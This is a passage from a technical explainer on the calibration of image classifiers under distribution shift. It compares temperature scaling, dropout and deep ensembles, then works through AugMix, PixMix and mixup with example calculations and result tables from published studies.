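Calibration got worse with increasing shift for every method. The paper's tables give quartiles over all the corrupted test sets. A quarter of the sets have values below the lower quartile and a quarter have values above the upper one, so these roughly represent mild and severe shift. Each method and measure has its own quartiles, which may come from different corruptions. For CIFAR-10 they are:

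| CIFAR-10 | ECE, lower | ECE, median | ECE, upper | NLL, lower | NLL, median | NLL, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.58 | 1.12 | 2.36 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.69 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.63 | 1.09 | 2.28 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 1.54 |

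(The paper's table has the labels of the lower and upper NLL quartiles the wrong way round.)

Ensembles had the lowest NLL throughout and by far the lowest ECE under severe shift. Under mild shift, dropout and temperature scaling had slightly lower ECEs than ensembles. Full dropout did better than temperature scaling on both measures, clearly at the median but barely at the upper quartile.

The ImageNet results are less tidy:

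| ImageNet | ECE, lower | ECE, median | ECE, upper | NLL, lower | NLL, median | NLL, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 1.86 | 2.91 | 4.31 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 1.85 | 2.84 | 4.19 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 1.96 | 3.05 | 4.57 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 1.83 | 2.86 | 4.21 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 3.66 |

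Ensembles again did best overall. Dropout had a much lower ECE than the plain network but a higher NLL at every quartile. Its Brier score was also worse, for example 0.754 against 0.733 at the median. These scores are not divided by the number of classes, although the paper's formula includes that division. When NLL and the Brier score, both proper scoring rules, get worse while ECE improves, the most likely explanation is worse refinement. An untuned dropout rate could easily cause this.

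Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling, but on ImageNet their tables support this only for ECE. They also write that last-layer dropout did worse than the plain network on shifted images. On CIFAR-10, this is true for ECE, though the differences are small, while last-layer dropout had slightly lower NLL than the plain network at the median and upper quartile. On ImageNet, last-layer dropout beat the plain network on ECE, NLL and the Brier score at all three quartiles. A safer conclusion is that last-layer dropout gave little or no protection on CIFAR-10 and about as much as temperature scaling on ImageNet.

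Ensembles had the highest accuracy under shift, though the paper shows accuracy only in plots. An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one, so the gain might have come from size alone. To check this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks on CIFAR-10. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals under medium to strong shift. Most of the benefit of ensembles came from the first five networks, and extra dropout passes also helped less after about five.

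The ranking was different on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, where stochastic variational inference, which learns a mean and a spread for every weight, did best. This method was hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

### Why one temperature cannot follow a shift

Temperature scaling uses only the logits, so a clear photo and a foggy one with the same logits get the same corrected confidence, even if the network makes far more mistakes on foggy photos.

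The problem remains when the network's confidence falls somewhat under shift. For example, a ten-class network might have 98% confidence and 95% accuracy on clean images, but 90% confidence and 60% accuracy on badly blurred ones, with the leftover probability spread evenly over the other nine classes. A temperature of 1.18 lowers its clean confidence to 95%, matching its accuracy, but lowers its confidence on blurred images only to 82%, which is still 22 points too high. Calibrating it on the blurred images would take a temperature of 1.69, which would lower its clean confidence to 80%, 15 points below its accuracy.

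| | Accuracy | Confidence, $T=1$ | Confidence, $T=1.18$ | Confidence, $T=1.69$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 98% | 95% | 80% |
| Blurred | 60% | 90% | 82% | 60% |

In this example, the clean-data temperature is still better than none, as it was on corrupted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But it can also make results worse. Ovadia and colleagues tested the methods on a dataset of online advertisements, simulating shift by randomly replacing some input values. At the upper quartile, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.135 to 0.149 and the NLL from 0.99 to 1.05. A temperature below 1 would explain this, because it raises all confidences to correct underconfidence on ordinary data, which is the wrong direction once accuracy drops.

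Unlike temperature scaling, dropout and ensembles can use the disagreement between passes or networks, which can grow with the shift. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, measured this disagreement for an 18-layer ResNet with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all the predictions are identical. Between clean CIFAR-10 and the strongest corruptions, the divergence rose from 0.022 to 0.088 for Monte Carlo dropout and from 0.037 to 0.176 for a deep ensemble. With last-layer dropout, every pass uses the same features from the earlier layers. If fog distorts those features, it distorts them identically in every pass, which probably limits how much the passes can disagree.

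### Later tests on corrupted CIFAR-10

Seligmann and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with 50 dropout passes and a dropout rate of 0.1, and published the accuracies. Their signed ECE also makes it possible to work out the mean confidence:

| Method | Images | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | Clean | 92.5% | 97.0% | 0.045 | 0.30 |
| Plain network | Strength 5 | 68.9% | 90.6% | 0.217 | 1.49 |
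| Monte Carlo dropout | Clean | 92.7% | 92.0% | 0.008 | 0.22 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Strength 5 | 62.9% | 77.0% | 0.141 | 1.31 |
| Deep ensemble | Clean | 94.4% | 94.1% | 0.010 | 0.17 |
| Deep ensemble | Strength 5 | 73.3% | 80.8% | 0.075 | 0.94 |

The plain network's accuracy fell by 24 points, but its confidence fell by only 6. With dropout, accuracy fell by 30 points and confidence by 15. Dropout matched the plain network's accuracy at strength 1 but was 3 points behind at strength 3 and 6 points behind at strength 5. It still had a lower ECE and NLL, so dropout improved calibration here while raising the error rate.

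At strength 5, the ensemble was more confident than the dropout network but better calibrated, because its accuracy was 10 points higher. It was also better calibrated than the plain network, because it was both more accurate and less confident.

A low ECE under severe shift can also be partly a coincidence. SWAG, which samples weights from a distribution fitted to the weights a network passes through during training, had an ECE of 0.018 at strength 5. But it was underconfident by 4 points on clean images, so the drop in accuracy under shift brought its accuracy closer to its confidence.

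Zamyatin and colleagues found the same ranking on ECE and NLL using four passes for dropout and four networks for the ensemble. At strength 5, the ECE was 0.323 for the plain network, 0.251 for dropout and 0.206 for the ensemble, and the NLL was 2.55, 2.05 and 1.68 respectively. Dropout didn't reduce accuracy under shift in their test. It scored 57.8%, compared with 55.8% for the plain network and 57.5% for the ensemble.

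Their ensemble's ECE was nearly three times what Seligmann and colleagues reported at the same strength, so the absolute numbers depend on the network and its training. One possible reason for the difference is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages from the training images. These averages may not fit shifted images, and Seligmann and colleagues used a different kind of normalisation on CIFAR-10 to avoid this problem.

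### Natural shifts and newer networks

Monte Carlo dropout did much worse on natural shifts. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on three image datasets, then tested the networks on wildlife photos from new camera locations, satellite images from different years, and cell images from new laboratory batches.

| Test images | Plain network: accuracy, ECE | Monte Carlo dropout: accuracy, ECE | Deep ensemble: accuracy, ECE |
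|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife, 182 classes | 70.8%, 0.140 | 71.0%, 0.138 | 75.2%, 0.019 |
| Satellite, 62 classes | 51.8%, 0.353 | 51.5%, 0.349 | 56.9%, 0.128 |
| Cells, 1,139 classes | 8.3%, 0.262 | 8.3%, 0.288 | 12.2%, 0.071 |

Dropout barely changed the first two results and made calibration worse on the third. The position of the dropout layers may partly explain this. For the satellite and cell images, the ensembles of dropout networks applied dropout only to the final classification layer. If the single dropout networks did the same, the benchmark tested only last-layer dropout on those images.

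A direct comparison on text supports the same conclusion. Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the star ratings of product reviews. On reviews by new authors, full dropout cut the ECE from 0.067 to 0.020, while last-layer dropout left it at 0.069. Ensembles hardly helped on this task, with an ECE of 0.058. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the networks were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained weights.

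Newer results on images are also mixed. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) combined dropout and ensembles with standard gradient descent and with sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. Dropout and ensembles of five models both lowered the ECE on ordinary test images. On out-of-distribution data, ensembles still worked well, but dropout hurt performance with both training methods.

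*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) tested a pretrained vision transformer on ImageNet-C, both alone and in a deep ensemble of four. As the corruptions got stronger, the single model's ECE rose from 4% to 10%, while the ensemble's stayed at about 1–2%. But when convolutional networks were trained from scratch and tested on corrupted CIFAR-100, the deep ensemble's ECE passed 16%. Averaging can reduce overconfidence only to the extent that the networks disagree, and even separately trained networks can be confidently wrong about the same images.

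Averaging can also worsen calibration when a network is underconfident. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026), a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 were both slightly underconfident on brain scans from the same source as their training data. Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes gave the transformer an ECE of 0.070, compared with 0.066 for a single pass without dropout. Temperature scaling with an average temperature of 0.62, which raises confidence, cut the single-pass ECE to 0.020.

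## AugMix: augmentation that keeps the label

Deep ensembles stayed better calibrated on corrupted images partly because they made fewer mistakes, but an ensemble of ten networks takes ten times the computation of one. Data augmentation can also reduce mistakes on shifted images, and the trained network still makes only one prediction per image. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that distorts each training photo in several ways, blends the results and trains the network to give similar predictions on all versions. The label stays the same because every version comes from the same photo. Mixup, a rival method, blends two different photos, so it must blend their labels too.

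### One photo through the algorithm

AugMix uses nine simple operations. Five are geometric, such as rotating the image or shifting it sideways. Four change the colours, for example by posterizing (reducing the number of shades) or solarizing (inverting bright pixels). For a photo of a cat, the program takes these steps:

1. Draw three chains, each with one to three random operations of random strength. Suppose the first chain rotates the photo, the second shifts and then posterizes it, and the third solarizes it.
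2. Draw three weights that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution. With the default setting, all combinations are equally likely. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.
3. Average the three distorted photos pixel by pixel with these weights.
4. Draw a number $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, which is uniform by default. Suppose $m = 0.4$. The final image is then 40% original photo and 60% mixture.
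5. Repeat all this to get a second version of the photo.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x_{\text{orig}} + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x_{\text{orig}})$$

If a pixel has a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the chains give 180, 128 and 55 at that position, the mixture's brightness there is $0.5 \times 180 + 0.3 \times 128 + 0.2 \times 55 = 139.4$. The final pixel's brightness is $0.4 \times 200 + 0.6 \times 139.4 \approx 164$.

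The network then predicts the class of the original and of both versions. The loss is the usual NLL on the original plus a penalty for disagreement:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln p_{\text{orig}}(y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}, \qquad \text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{v=1}^{3}\sum_k p_k^{(v)} \ln\frac{p_k^{(v)}}{M_k}$$

Here $M$ is the average of the three predictions, and JS is their Jensen–Shannon divergence. AugMix uses $\lambda = 12$, according to *How to augment your ViTs?* (2021), which adopted the same loss. Suppose the predictions are:

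| | Cat | Dog | Horse | Divergence from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 8% | 2% | 0.117 |
| Version 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.006 |
| Version 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.090 |
| Average | 70% | 22.7% | 7.3% | |

The JS divergence is the mean of the last column, 0.071, so the penalty is 0.85. The NLL on the original image adds 0.11, for a total loss of 0.96. If the network gave "cat" 75% on all three images and split the rest between dog and horse the same way each time, the loss would be 0.29.

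### How each part could affect confidence

The varied inputs should mainly help accuracy. A network that has learned to recognise cats through many distortions will probably lose less accuracy on a new distortion, which can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy even if the training doesn't change its confidence.

A chain of several operations can make a photo unrecognisable, and a network trained to predict "cat" confidently for such an image learns to be overconfident. AugMix limits this damage by mixing the outputs of several chains and adding back some of the original, which keeps the cat visible. Another option is to change the label, and *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* (2023) examines which labels augmented images should get.

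The consistency loss could raise or lower confidence. In the example, the network can reduce the penalty by becoming less confident on the original or more confident on the distorted versions. The first change would counteract ordinary overconfidence, but the second is justified only if the network classifies distorted images correctly about as often as the originals. In thick fog, where accuracy drops, a network that has learned to give the same answer regardless of distortion may not lower its confidence enough.

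### Results on the corruption benchmarks

The AugMix paper doesn't use ECE. It reports the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2}$$

RMS error gives large gaps more weight than ECE does. If half the predictions have a gap of 2 points and half a gap of 18, the ECE is 10% but the RMS error is 12.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues also used bins of only 100 predictions. Chance alone produces gaps of a few points in bins that small, so differences of a point or two between low values mean little.

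They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The averages are:

| Training method | Error, clean CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-10-C | Error, CIFAR-100-C | RMS, clean CIFAR-10 | RMS, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (crop and flip) | 5.4% | 29.0% | 55.6% | 5.7% | 23.0% |
| Cutout | 4.9% | 30.2% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| CutMix | 5.0% | 30.3% | 55.5% | 4.2% | 19.6% |
| AutoAugment | 5.0% | 26.0% | 52.5% | 4.6% | 17.4% |
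| Mixup | 5.2% | 23.5% | 52.6% | 13.9% | 11.4% |
| Adversarial training | 17.3% | 27.2% | 55.2% | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 12.5% | 38.3% | 3.6% | 8.5% |

Cutout blanks out a patch of the image, and CutMix replaces a patch with one from another image. AutoAugment searches for the combination of operations that gives the best accuracy. Adversarial training uses images with small changes chosen to fool the network.

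AugMix more than halved both the classification error and the calibration error on CIFAR-10-C without raising the classification error on clean images. Between clean and corrupted images, standard training lost 23.6 points of accuracy and its RMS calibration error rose by 17.3 points, while AugMix lost 7.4 points of accuracy and its RMS calibration error rose by 4.9. In both cases, calibration error rose by roughly 0.7 points per point of accuracy lost, which suggests that AugMix was better calibrated mainly because it stayed more accurate. Adversarial training halved the calibration error with almost no gain in accuracy under shift, so its benefit must have come from lower confidence.

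Even among the AugMix networks, lower classification error did not always come with better calibration. The simplest network, an all-convolutional one, had the highest classification error on CIFAR-10-C (15.0%) but the lowest RMS calibration error (5.2%). A DenseNet had a classification error of 12.7% and an RMS calibration error of 11.7%.

For ImageNet-C, the paper reports the mean corruption error (mCE), which divides the error on each corruption type by that of AlexNet, an early network. An mCE of 70% therefore means that the error is, on average, 70% of AlexNet's. With a ResNet-50, AugMix lowered the mCE from 80.6% to 68.4% and the clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. AutoAugment reached an mCE of 72.7%. Combining AugMix with training images repainted in other visual styles lowered the mCE to 64.9% but raised the clean error to 25.2%.

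The paper shows calibration on ImageNet-C only in plots. As the corruptions got stronger, AugMix did better than standard training on both RMS calibration error and the Brier score. With ensembles and AugMix, the RMS calibration error stayed roughly steady even as the error rate rose. The paper doesn't report NLL.

### What the ablation separates

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a Wide ResNet with some parts of AugMix left out:

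| Training method | Error, CIFAR-10-C | Error, CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random operations + consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Random operations + mixing | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Variety contributes most, with a gain of about 10 points on both datasets. Mixing adds about 4 more, and the consistency loss another 2 to 4 after that. (Adding mixup on top of AugMix raised the CIFAR-10-C error to 13.3%.)

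This ablation measures only classification error, so it can't show which part of AugMix improves calibration. *PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021), which introduces a successor that mixes training photos with fractals, provides some indirect evidence. It tests AugMix without the consistency loss, because that loss needs at least three times as much memory per batch. On CIFAR-10-C, this version still cut the RMS calibration error from 22.7% to 9.4%. Full AugMix had cut it from 27.6% to 8.7% on a narrower Wide ResNet. The training set-ups differ, but most of the calibration gain seems to remain without the consistency loss.

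### Do the operations resemble the test distortions?

To avoid training AugMix on images close to those in the test, Hendrycks and colleagues removed the contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout operations from the AutoAugment set they started with. They also used no noise or blur, so that no operation overlapped with the benchmark.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that this isn't enough. An average of several shifted copies of a photo looks much like motion blur. In their experiment, networks trained on such averages did much better on motion-blurred images, although none had trained on motion blur, while colour operations gave no such benefit. Solarizing also resembles impulse noise, since both insert bright pixels.

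To test this more widely, they used a trained network's internal features to measure the distance between each corruption type's average effect and the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. They then trained networks with all 512 possible subsets of the nine operations. A smaller distance went with a lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types, so one close match among many samples was often enough to reduce the error.

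Next, they wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like the original benchmark, at strengths that gave a standard network about the same error as the original corruptions did. On CIFAR-10, AugMix's error rose from 11.1% on the old corruptions to 16.0% on the new ones, while standard training stayed at about 27%. On ImageNet, AugMix's error rose from 49.2% to 52.4%, compared with about 58% for standard training on both sets. AugMix lost around 30% of its advantage over standard training on CIFAR-10 and 40% on ImageNet. It gave almost no benefit on some of the new corruptions, such as "inverse sparkles" on ImageNet, where its error was 76.4%, against 76.7% for standard training.

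The objection is therefore partly right: similarity to the benchmark explains some of the gain but not most of it. Mintun and colleagues measured only error, but *PixMix* includes the RMS calibration error on both sets of corruptions, again with AugMix trained without its consistency loss:

| Dataset | Corruptions | Standard | AugMix | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 22.7% | 9.4% | 3.7% |
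| CIFAR-10 | Dissimilar | 22.4% | 12.6% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Original | 31.2% | 18.8% | 8.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dissimilar | 30.9% | 22.5% | 8.9% |
| ImageNet | Original | 12.0% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet | Dissimilar | 20.7% | 15.0% | 5.8% |

AugMix's calibration advantage shrank on the two CIFAR datasets by about as much as its error advantage did. On ImageNet, the calibration advantage grew from 2.8 to 5.7 points.

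### A different augmentation for each ensemble member

Averaging helps calibration when the networks disagree, so training each one on different images might help further. Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, tested this with BatchEnsemble, a cheap ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Each of the four members got AugMix images of a different strength, from 1 to 4. In the comparison ensemble, all four got strength 3. They left out the consistency loss and reported ECE:

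| Training method | CIFAR-10-C: error, ECE | CIFAR-100-C: error, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 26.5%, 0.135 | 50.1%, 0.199 |
| BatchEnsemble | 27.0%, 0.132 | 50.8%, 0.199 |
| With AugMix, same strength | 11.4%, 0.044 | 34.3%, 0.107 |
| With AugMix, different strengths | 11.6%, 0.043 | 34.0%, 0.102 |
| With stochastic depth, same rate | 26.0%, 0.156 | 50.2%, 0.287 |
| With stochastic depth, different rates | 26.3%, 0.142 | 50.0%, 0.247 |

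Using different strengths lowered the ECE in every comparison, but with AugMix the difference was tiny and could be due to chance. One sentence in the paper reverses the direction of this difference by mistake. Nearly all the improvement came from using AugMix at all, rather than from using different strengths.

These figures also suggest that AugMix both preserves accuracy and keeps confidence closer to it as it falls. For BatchEnsemble alone, the ECE rose by about half a point for every point of accuracy lost between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With AugMix at different strengths, it rose by a little over a third of a point. Blending in the original photo seems to matter little here, since the ECE without it was barely higher, at 0.046 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.107 on CIFAR-100-C.

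By contrast, stochastic depth, a method related to dropout that randomly skips some of the network's connections, raised BatchEnsemble's ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 0.199 to at least 0.247, although it slightly lowered the error.

### Newer methods that keep the label

PixMix repeatedly combines a training photo, by addition or multiplication, with fractals, images that strongly activate a network's units, or altered copies of the photo itself. None of these pictures belongs to a different class, so the photo keeps its label. PixMix had lower error than AugMix on all the corruption benchmarks in the paper and much better calibration, but AugMix was trained without its consistency loss, which put it at a disadvantage.

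The choice of pictures affected calibration more than classification error. On CIFAR-100-C, PixMix had a classification error of 30.5% and an RMS calibration error of 8.1%. When Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues mixed photos only with altered copies of themselves, as AugMix does, classification error rose to 34.1% and calibration error nearly doubled to 15.5%. Mixing only with the unrelated pictures gave the lowest calibration error, 6.0%, but a classification error of 31.1%, slightly higher than PixMix's.

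*IPMix* (2023) blends fractals into whole images and into patches, and combines this with AugMix-style operations. On ImageNet-C, its RMS error was 7.1%, compared with 7.2% for PixMix and 8.1% for AugMix. The gaps were larger on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, with IPMix at 7.0%, PixMix at 12.3% and AugMix at 13.1%. On CIFAR-100, applying IPMix's operations one after another instead of mixing separate chains slightly lowered the corruption error, from 28.1% to 27.4%, but raised the RMS error from 3.8% to 13.5%.

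The calibration ranking of older methods varies more between papers. In *PixMix*, AugMix had a lower mCE on ImageNet-C than AutoAugment and mixup, but its RMS calibration error was higher, at 9.2% compared with 8.0% for AutoAugment and 7.3% for mixup. In *IPMix*, AugMix had a lower calibration error than mixup, at 8.1% compared with 9.3%.

A more serious counterexample comes from Matymov, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection*. They trained a pretrained ResNet-50 for ten more epochs with a Bayesian last layer and tested it on ImageNet-C:

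| Augmentation | Error, ImageNet-C | ECE, clean | ECE, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 61.7% | 0.043 | 0.062 |
| CutMix | 63.3% | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| AugMix | 61.5% | 0.084 | 0.156 |
| AugMix, learned strength | 60.7% | 0.083 | 0.149 |

AugMix had about the same error as mixup but two and a half times the ECE. One likely reason is that mixup and CutMix use soft labels, which discourage high confidence, while AugMix keeps the full label. Ten epochs may also be too few for AugMix to change a pretrained network much. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without augmentation, so we can't tell whether AugMix made calibration worse or improved it less.

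Matymov and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why augmentation might cause overconfidence. If a Bayesian method treats $K$ altered copies of a photo as $K$ independent photos, it counts the evidence $K$ times and underestimates its uncertainty by a factor of about $\sqrt{K}$. They avoid this by averaging the predictions over the copies, so that each photo counts once. They also learn the augmentation strength during training. The proof assumes a simple bell-shaped posterior, and they admit this assumption may not hold for large networks. In their ImageNet-C test, learning AugMix's strength lowered the ECE by only 0.007.

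Choosing the augmentation strength on clean images can also worsen calibration on corrupted ones. In a CIFAR-10 test with mixup, a conventional search gave an ECE of 0.010 on clean images and 0.127 on corrupted ones. Learning the strength during training gave an ECE of 0.047 on clean images and 0.076 on corrupted ones, and raised accuracy on the corrupted images by 6 points.

Many recent papers leave calibration out of their tests on shifted images. *S²-FracMix* (2026) reached 53.8% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 51.4% for the best rival it tested, but compared only accuracy in that test. *InstructMixup* (2026) lowered the error on noisy ImageNet images by 5.5 points, but reported ECE for ordinary CIFAR-100 images and not for the noisy ones. In a bachelor's thesis, *A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods*, Gong (2026) measured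 both accuracy and ECE on corrupted everyday photos and medical images. The two didn't always improve together, and the effects of augmentation varied with the type of image and the network.

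## Mixup combined with dropout and ensembles

Unlike AugMix, mixup blends labels as well as images. Training on these soft labels lowers a network's confidence, which usually improves calibration if the network is overconfident. But averaging over dropout passes or ensemble members also lowers confidence, so combining it with mixup can make the classifier underconfident.

### One mixed image and its soft label

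For each training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, mixup picks a random partner $x_j$ with label $y_j$ and blends images and labels in the same proportions:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

The share $\lambda$ comes from a Beta($\alpha$, $\alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 1$, all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With a smaller $\alpha$, most values are near 0 or 1, so one photo dominates the blend. With a large $\alpha$, most blends are nearly even.

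Suppose $\lambda = 0.7$ and mixup blends a cat with a dog. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat photo and 50 in the dog photo becomes $0.7 \times 200 + 0.3 \times 50 = 155$. The soft label is 70% cat, 30% dog and 0% horse, and the training loss weights the two classes accordingly:

$$\text{loss} = -0.7 \ln p(\text{cat}) - 0.3 \ln p(\text{dog})$$

A network that assigns 99% to cat and 0.9% to dog has a loss of 1.42. Assigning 70% to cat and 30% to dog reduces the loss to 0.61, the lowest possible for this image.

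Label smoothing is a simpler way to make soft labels. It leaves the images alone and moves a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the probability from the true class to the other classes:

$$\tilde{y}_k = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{for the true class}\\ \varepsilon/(K-1) & \text{for each of the other } K-1 \text{ classes}\end{cases}$$

With ten classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the true class gets 90% and each of the others 1.1%.

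### Why soft labels lower confidence

A "hard" label assigns 100% probability to one class, so training can always lower the loss by raising the true class's logit further above the others. With ten classes, a lead of 4.4 over each of the others gives a confidence of 90% and a loss of 0.11, while a lead of 10 gives 99.96% and a loss of 0.0004. With the smoothed label above, the loss is lowest at a lead of 4.4, where it is 0.54, and rises to 1.00 at a lead of 10, so raising confidence above 90% increases the loss.

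*On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses an earlier result to explain that mixup includes a hidden form of label smoothing. With $\alpha = 1$, the larger share in each blend of two images averages 75%. With ten balanced classes, the average label for a blend that is mostly cat is therefore 77.5% cat and 2.5% for each other class. The rest of mixup's effect on the labels is random variation around this average.

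Training on blends usually makes a network less confident on ordinary photos too. The network could instead learn to be less confident only on blends and stay fully confident on ordinary photos, because blending also moves the images a quarter of the way towards the average training image.

### Mixup in single networks

Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, were the first to study mixup's effect on calibration. They found that it improved calibration for several types of network and datasets, including ImageNet, but that the mixing strength mattered. These are their results for an 18-layer ResNet on clean test images:

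| Training method | CIFAR-10: accuracy, ECE | CIFAR-100: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1%, 2.3% | 78.3%, 4.9% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 or 0.5 | 96.2%, 1.9% | 79.6%, 3.5% |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0%, 10.0% | 79.5%, 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 | 95.5%, 8.9% | 79.1%, 6.6% |

They used $\alpha = 0.4$ on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. With $\alpha = 1$, accuracy was almost as high, but the network became underconfident.

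To find out whether the blended images or the soft labels improved calibration, they trained networks on blended images with the hard label of the dominant photo. These networks did not get the calibration benefit of full mixup. When they trained for 1,000 epochs instead of 200, the standard network's training loss fell to almost zero, while the mixup network's loss stayed well above that and its ECE did not rise. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' explanation that overconfidence grows once a network has fitted its training images.

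Mixup also lowered confidence on random noise and on photos of unknown classes, where it did better than Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes. These images can't be used to detect underconfidence, though. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggested combining mixup with dropout or ensembles but did not test this.

### Adding mixup to an ensemble

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) tested mixup combined with dropout and ensembles in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-10, a 28-layer network with ten times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They averaged predictions in three ways: Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, BatchEnsemble with four members, and deep ensembles of four networks. For mixup they used $\alpha = 1$, which had given the best results in their search.

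Mixup raised accuracy on clean images for all three methods but also raised ECE. The paper shows the dropout results only in plots. The others are below, with the value before each arrow for training without mixup:

| Ensemble and dataset | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | Corrupted accuracy | Corrupted ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.2% → 97.0% | 1.8% → 6.4% | 77.5% → 80.0% | 12.9% → 9.3% |
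| BatchEnsemble, CIFAR-100 | 81.9% → 83.1% | 2.8% → 9.7% | 54.1% → 59.3% | 19.1% → 8.8% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-10 | 96.7% → 97.1% | 0.8% → 6.2% | 76.8% → 83.3% | 9.8% → 8.0% |
| Deep ensemble, CIFAR-100 | 82.7% → 83.9% | 2.1% → 9.4% | 54.1% → 61.0% | 13.8% → 8.9% |

On CIFAR-10, the higher ECE on clean images must come mostly from underconfidence, because at 97% accuracy overconfidence can contribute at most 3 points. Reliability diagrams for CIFAR-100 also show underconfidence, but only in the classifiers trained with mixup, and more in the mixup BatchEnsemble than in a single mixup network.

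*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) reports dropout results for networks trained with mixup. Averaging raised the ECE from 6.6% to 7.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 4.9% to 9.1% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, therefore, most of the error was present before averaging.

Wen and colleagues argue that mixup and ensembles both correct overconfidence, so combining them corrects it twice. In their account, mixup's soft labels help a single network because it has no other way to show uncertainty, whereas an ensemble already shows it through disagreement between its members. If this is right, other soft labels should also harm the calibration of ensembles. Consistent with this, label smoothing worsened the ECE of all three methods on CIFAR-10, especially at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ or more.

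On ImageNet, the problem was much smaller. Mixup raised BatchEnsemble's ECE only from 2.0% to 2.1%, a difference too small to mean much.

Setting $\alpha = 1$ probably made the mixup ensembles more underconfident on CIFAR. In Thulasidasan and colleagues' tests, that setting made even single networks underconfident, while values around 0.4 improved calibration. A mixup ensemble with a smaller $\alpha$ might therefore be much less underconfident.

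### Why the same combination helped on corrupted images

On corrupted images, ordinary networks are much more overconfident, so lowering their confidence is less likely to overshoot. Suppose mixup and averaging together lower confidence by 8 points and leave accuracy unchanged:

| Images | Accuracy | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 98% | 90% | 2 points over | 6 points under |
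| Corrupted | 75% | 90% | 82% | 15 points over | 7 points over |

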